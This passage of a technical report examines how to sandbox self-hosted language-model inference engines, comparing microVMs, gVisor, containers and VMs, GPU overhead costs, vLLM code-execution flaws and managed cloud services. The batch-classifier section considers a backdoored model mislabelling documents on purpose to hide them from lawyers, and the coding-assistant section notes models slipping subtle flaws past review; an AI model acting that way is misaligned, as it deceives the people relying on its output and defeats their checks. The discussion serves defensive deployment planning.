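| How far does the operator trust the source? | A known publisher released the model, and the files match a pinned revision | Use a virtual machine unless the host holds nothing else of value, and test for backdoors |
| Does the artefact contain code? | It has only weights, configuration, tokenizer and a template that someone has read | Review the code and move it into the engine, or refuse the model |
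| What data does the model see? | Everyone who reads the answers may also read the input | Fix the output format, separate customers and keep text out of logs |
| What can its outputs trigger? | A person reads them and decides what to do | Run tools in their own sandbox and check permission for each request |

Trust in a model's files, the secrecy of the data it handles, and what its tools can change each affect different restrictions, so an operator shouldn't combine them into one score. A model from an unknown publisher that sorts published court judgments needs strong isolation, but the judgments contain no secrets for it to leak. A well-known model that can change a company's software needs strict limits on its tools, even if the company fully trusts the model's files.

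The operator should also consider who wrote the data. A public web page contains no secrets, but a stranger may have written it to exploit a bug in the engine or to steer the model's answer. If strangers can write any of the input, the operator should assume that someone will eventually take over the engine, and choose the isolation boundary based on what else is on the host.

When a restriction breaks something, the operator can work through four steps:

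1. Name the function that fails and the people who need it.
2. Look for a way to provide it outside the engine.
3. If there isn't one, grant the narrowest exception that works, to that deployment only, and set a date for reviewing it.
4. If the exception would let confidential data reach someone who isn't entitled to it, drop the function.

The table applies this procedure to three deployments.

| | Batch classifier | Internal chat model | Coding assistant |
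|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | MicroVM or gVisor, without a GPU | Hardened container on a server with nothing else of value | Virtual machine with a GPU for the engine, a microVM per task for the tools |
| Privileges | Reads one batch, writes one file | Own account, one GPU, read-only weights | Engine as for chat; tools get a copy of one code repository and no credentials |
| Egress | No network | No network, only a socket to the gateway | None for the engine; tools reach one package server |
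| Functions lost | Immediate answers, explanations, exact scores | Web search, document search, fetching files from links | Web search, direct changes to shared code, tests on live systems |
| Exceptions | None | GPU device files, one driver module loaded in advance | Approved packages, a test database with invented data |
| Risk left | Wrong labels that nobody checks | An engine flaw exposes current conversations | Flawed code that passes review |

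### A document classifier run in batches

Suppose the law firm wants to sort 400,000 archived documents into ten types. It has a small model in safetensors format from a known publisher. The documents are confidential, and opposing parties wrote some of them.

A small classifier can run on ordinary processors, so it doesn't need a GPU driver. The firm can then use a microVM even if its microVM software doesn't accept GPUs, and gVisor has no driver commands to forward. Neither should slow the work much. VMware, which sells virtual machine software, reports that several models, including one with eight billion weights, ran about as fast in a virtual machine on Intel processors as they did without one. At Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, 70% of applications had less than 1% overhead under gVisor and another 25% had less than 3%, according to gVisor (2021). Those were ordinary applications,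 and a classifier on a processor is more like them than a GPU engine is.

Speed hardly matters here anyway. At two documents a second, the archive takes about 56 hours, and a 3% slowdown adds less than two.

For each client, a trusted program copies the documents into a new sandbox and waits for a file of labels. It accepts the file only if it contains exactly one of the ten types for each document. The program then deletes the sandbox, so nothing from one client's documents can remain for the next batch.

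The remaining risk is that the model mislabels documents on purpose, for example by marking a damaging letter "other" so that no lawyer reads it. The firm can have someone check a random sample. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a backdoor affects only 20 of the 400,000 documents, the chance falls to about 1.5%. The firm therefore shouldn't rely on a label alone to decide that nobody needs to read a document.

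### An internal chat model on one server

*Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) describes a chat service that the French security company Synacktiv built for its own staff. It runs gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI whose files take up about 60 gibibytes, on a 96-gigabyte card that cost about €9,000. The remaining memory holds four conversations of up to 126,000 tokens each, in separate slots so that users don't share cached data.

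The engine, llama.cpp, runs in a container without network access and answers through a Unix socket. A proxy forwards only requests to endpoints that the company has reviewed, which is sensible because llama.cpp's `/slots` endpoint once revealed every user's prompts. The container also maps the engine's account to a host account that owns nothing, so an attacker who escapes the container has few rights on the host.

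One of Synacktiv's restrictions, which stopped the kernel from loading new modules, broke the service. Modules are pieces of kernel code that Linux can add while running, and CUDA failed to start because it silently tries to load one called `nvidia-uvm`. The fix was to load that module when the server starts and lock the kernel afterwards, so the exception covers only that module.

The `nvidia-uvm` module, however, manages memory for every GPU in the server, so a flaw in it could expose one team's data to another even if each team has its own GPU. Senges therefore also tested Vulkan, a general interface for graphics and computation that llama.cpp can use instead of CUDA. With Vulkan, the model read prompts 2% to 8.6% more slowly than with CUDA, depending on their length, and wrote answers only 0.2% more slowly.

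Removing a shared device is worth that small drawback, but it isn't clear that Vulkan is safer overall. According to gVisor's documentation, Vulkan needs the driver's graphics functions, which gVisor blocks by default. Switching to Vulkan may therefore expose an operator to different driver flaws instead.

Senges rejected a virtual machine because it would be slower, harder to administer and tedious to upgrade. The performance argument looks weak, because VMware measured a difference of only 1% or 2% between a virtual machine and the bare hardware when running Llama 2 70B on a server with eight H200 cards. That test used NVIDIA's GPU-sharing software, so it doesn't measure passthrough directly. The administrative argument is fair for a single server with one group of users. If four teams with conflicting clients each had a card in that server, separate virtual machines would be worth the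 work.

Synacktiv's first version has no document search, no connections to other systems and no tools, so users have to paste in whatever they want the model to read. Most people can probably accept this for translation and proofreading. It is more irritating for questions about a large collection of files, and the first requests for exceptions are likely to involve this kind of work. Document search can run outside the engine and add the relevant passages to the prompt, as long as it checks each user's permissions.

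An attacker who takes over llama.cpp can still read all four conversations. A monitor like GIFT could keep users apart inside one engine, and Shi and colleagues found that it cut the number of requests a server could handle within a fixed response time by at most 5%. But GIFT works with vLLM rather than llama.cpp, so a small company would do better to give the team with the most sensitive data a separate engine.

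### A coding assistant with tools

A coding assistant reads a company's source code, proposes changes and runs commands to test them. Some of what it reads comes from strangers, such as the documentation of public software packages, and its output triggers programs. The engine running the model therefore gets a virtual machine with its own GPU, and the commands run outside that machine.

The sandbox for the commands needs no GPU, so it can be a microVM that exists for one task. It contains a copy of one code repository and no passwords. The assistant submits its work as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines, and a developer decides whether to accept it. The build server must not test the patch automatically before the developer decides, because build servers usually hold credentials and the patch can contain any code.

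Such sandboxes add little overhead. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that each one used about 50 megabytes of memory when idle and 200 at its peak, and that 512 of them together took 5% of one server's memory. Running commands took about 2% of the total time for three different models. Even if a stronger boundary doubled the time spent running commands, a task would take about 2% longer.

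*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) counted how many of ten device commands got a response when a program sent them from inside each sandbox product. The three microVM products it tested responded to nine, while gVisor responded to three. In one microVM product, an ordinary program could also open a working interface for creating virtual machines. These counts measure how much an attacker can try, but a command that gets a response may be harmless. Still, the results show that an operator should remove unneeded device files from a microVM too.

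Cost can also decide which sandbox to use. Tencent, which runs sandboxes for AI agents, considered gVisor much cheaper than microVMs because gVisor runs inside ordinary virtual machines, whereas microVMs need physical servers (gVisor, 2026). That requirement depends on the cloud. Google Cloud supports nested virtualization, which lets microVMs run inside some of its virtual machines.

Without internet access, the assistant can't install packages. This is a serious loss, because the models in the tests relied on installing what each task needed. The company can run an internal server with approved packages and let the sandbox reach only that server. Like the model registry, it must not fetch missing files from the internet on request. Developers will have to wait when they need a new package, and this is likely to be the most unpopular restriction.

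The assistant might still add a subtle flaw that both the tests and the developer miss, and sandbox restrictions don't help with this. The company can refuse patches that touch login or payment code, or require a second reviewer for them, but either rule makes the assistant less useful where the work is hardest.

### What isolation costs in GPUs

If isolation takes a fraction *f* of each GPU's throughput, a service that kept *n* GPUs fully busy now needs

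*n* / (1 − *f*)

Suppose a service needs 10 GPUs without isolation, and isolation takes up 8% of GPU capacity. The service then needs 10 / 0.92 = 10.87 GPUs, so the operator has to provide 11. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the extra GPU costs 3 × 24 × 365 = $26,280 a year.

Measured overheads can be larger, as Wang and colleagues found on a confidential H100. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured a loss of up to 22% for one class of language models on a newer card, the B300, and found that a one-line change to the engine's settings closed 57% of the gap. The last row of the table assumes that the change would also recover 57% of the largest loss.

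| Case | Throughput lost | GPUs needed | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 8% | 10.87, so 11 | $26,280 |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 15% | 11.77, so 12 | $52,560 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | 12.11, so 13 | $78,840 |
| *The Serialized Bridge*, largest loss | 22% | 12.82, so 13 | $78,840 |
| The same after the change | About 9.5% | 11.05, so 12 | $52,560 |

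Results also vary between platforms. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found overheads below 10% on a confidential H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud. Overheads in that range would require 11 or 12 GPUs.

Because GPUs are bought whole, the added expense of a small overhead depends on spare capacity. If a service keeps ten GPUs completely busy, a virtual machine that takes 2% of throughput raises the requirement to 10.2 GPUs, so the operator pays for 11, the same as for an 8% loss. But few services are that busy. If the load is 9.5 GPUs, a 2% loss raises it to 9.7 and requires no extra GPU, while an 8% loss still requires an eleventh. An operator should measure spare capacity before comparing boundaries. For a firm with one GPU that is idle half the day, the staff time for maintaining the restrictions will usually cost more than the lost throughput.

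All the measured figures are for confidential computing, which doesn't confine a compromised engine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that an attacker who takes over the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. An operator who only wants to confine an engine would do better with an ordinary virtual machine, which avoids most of this overhead.

### How much isolation is enough

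Some practitioners hold that a weights-only file from a known publisher needs only a hardened container. They argue that the file can't run code, the publisher has a reputation to lose, and containers are easy to manage. Synacktiv's choice is close to this view. Senges finds it acceptable for containers to share NVIDIA's driver with the host because the network is isolated and anyone can audit the driver's published code.

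Others want a stronger boundary for every model, because an attack doesn't have to come from the model. gVisor's developers similarly point out that GPU applications include third-party libraries with the same kinds of flaws as any other software.

Three recorded flaws in vLLM bear on the claim about weights-only files. One, which ran a repository's Python at start-up, also worked from a local directory until version 0.14.0 fixed it, according to Nixpkgs Security Tracker. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes another, in which a model's configuration could make vLLM fetch and run Python. In the third, two model implementations ignored the operator's refusal of remote code. OSV records that this flaw remained after the other two were fixed, so an operator who updated to 0.14.0 immediately was still exposed until 0.18.0.

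Safetensors weights did not protect against any of these attacks, because the malicious content was in the configuration or the accompanying Python. A trustworthy publisher and a pinned revision would have helped, since the attacker had to control the repository or the local files. The label "weights-only" is reassuring only if someone has checked every other file in the directory.

Trusting a model's publisher doesn't protect against hostile requests. The flaw in vLLM's video processing could be exploited whichever model the engine was serving, which is a strong reason not to relax restrictions for well-known models.

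None of these engine flaws gives an attacker access to the host by itself. An attacker in a hardened container still needs a second flaw, for example in the GPU driver. *GPUBreach* (2026) found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses data from the GPU without checking it, and demonstrated an attack that gained administrator rights on the host even with the IOMMU on. That attack was done in a laboratory and started from memory errors in the GPU. No recorded attack has gone from one of the engine flaws above to the host this way. With passthrough, the driver runs in the guest, so the same attack should give control of the guest first.

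Whether to use a virtual machine therefore depends mostly on what an attacker would find on the host. If a dedicated server holds only the model and its users' questions, an attacker who breaks out of the engine into the host gains little more, so requiring a virtual machine seems excessive. If the host also runs other services, as the law firm's does, a container is too weak even for a model from the most reputable publisher. Keeping the engine's network closed matters in both cases, and it is much easier than moving from a container to a virtual machine.

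### What managed services impose

A cloud provider can enforce some of these restrictions for its customers. The services differ in whether they restrict the model's files, the network or the machine.

| Service | Formats refused | Functions refused | What the customer can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker with network isolation | None through this setting | All outbound calls, including to Amazon's storage | The host and the software that moves files in and out |
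| Bedrock Custom Model Import | Anything but safetensors weights; unlisted architectures and tokenizers | Batch inference, embedding models | The engine, its version and its isolation |
| GKE Sandbox | None | With gVisor, GPU work outside CUDA and fast links between machines; with microVMs, all GPU work | The physical host |
| Google Cloud's confidential virtual machine with an H100 | None | More than one GPU per machine | The hardware makers' own designs and keys |

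#### Amazon SageMaker

SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models, gives containers internet access by default. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* describes a setting, `EnableNetworkIsolation`, that blocks all outbound calls and withholds Amazon credentials from the container. SageMaker itself copies the model in and the results out. AWS requires this setting for models that other companies sell on its Marketplace, and it is a sensible default for imported models generally. Two of SageMaker's container types, Chainer and Reinforcement Learning, don't work with network isolation because they need direct access to storage.

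Network isolation can unexpectedly cut off a container's access to storage. In *Enabling Network Isolation for SageMaker Model with S3 Access*, a customer found that the container could no longer read or write files in S3, Amazon's storage service, even through a private connection. This follows from the design AWS describes. On a customer's private network, SageMaker normally creates one network interface for the container and another for storage and logs, but with isolation on, it creates only the second.

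The setting doesn't inspect the artefact, so a pickle file can still run code inside the container. A customer can confirm from inside the container that outbound connections fail, but can't examine the host.

#### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling models without managing servers, is much stricter about files. According to AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*, it accepts weights only as safetensors, from a fixed list of architectures that includes Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS. Text models must be smaller than 200 gigabytes. The law firm could probably import its summariser if the architecture is on the list, but not its clause-ranking model, whose architecture is the publisher's own. The batch classifier would have to process its documents one request at a time. Bedrock supports the architecture of Synacktiv's model, but only in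 one US region, which might rule out the service for a French company with confidential data.

Bedrock also changes the setting that adapts imported Llama 3 models to long texts. A customer should therefore repeat the output comparison on Bedrock with long documents, even if the converted model passed it in-house.

AWS advertises that customers don't have to manage the infrastructure, but they also can't inspect it. For example, the documentation gives 4.51.3 as the supported version of Transformers. GitLab's range of affected versions for CVE-2026-4372, the flaw that let a configuration file run code, includes 4.51.3, but SC Media's doesn't. A customer can't tell whether Bedrock loads models with that version or whether AWS has fixed the flaw in its own copy.

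#### GKE Sandbox and confidential machines

GKE Sandbox isolates containers and doesn't restrict model formats. Google Cloud supports only the latest and the default NVIDIA driver for each version of its container service, so a customer can't keep an older driver that an engine needs. On machines with Intel processors, Hyper-Threading is off by default under gVisor to prevent leaks between programs that share a core, but the customer still pays for the unused capacity.

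Changing the sandbox type can expose a service that the previous sandbox blocked. Containers under gVisor can't reach the node's metadata service, but containers in microVMs can unless the customer adds a network rule. Anyone who moves a coding assistant's tools from gVisor to microVMs for a stronger boundary has to add that rule at the same time.

A confidential virtual machine leaves nearly all the restrictions to the customer. Wang and colleagues note that Google Cloud offers confidential H100s only on a machine type with one GPU. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, so it won't fit on the 80-gigabyte card unless the customer compresses it. In return, the customer can use attestation to check which software started, and Schambach and colleagues found that their attestation system didn't slow inference any further. The customer still has to configure the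 machine correctly. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which stops a machine from starting unapproved system software, and they don't claim that their configuration was secure.
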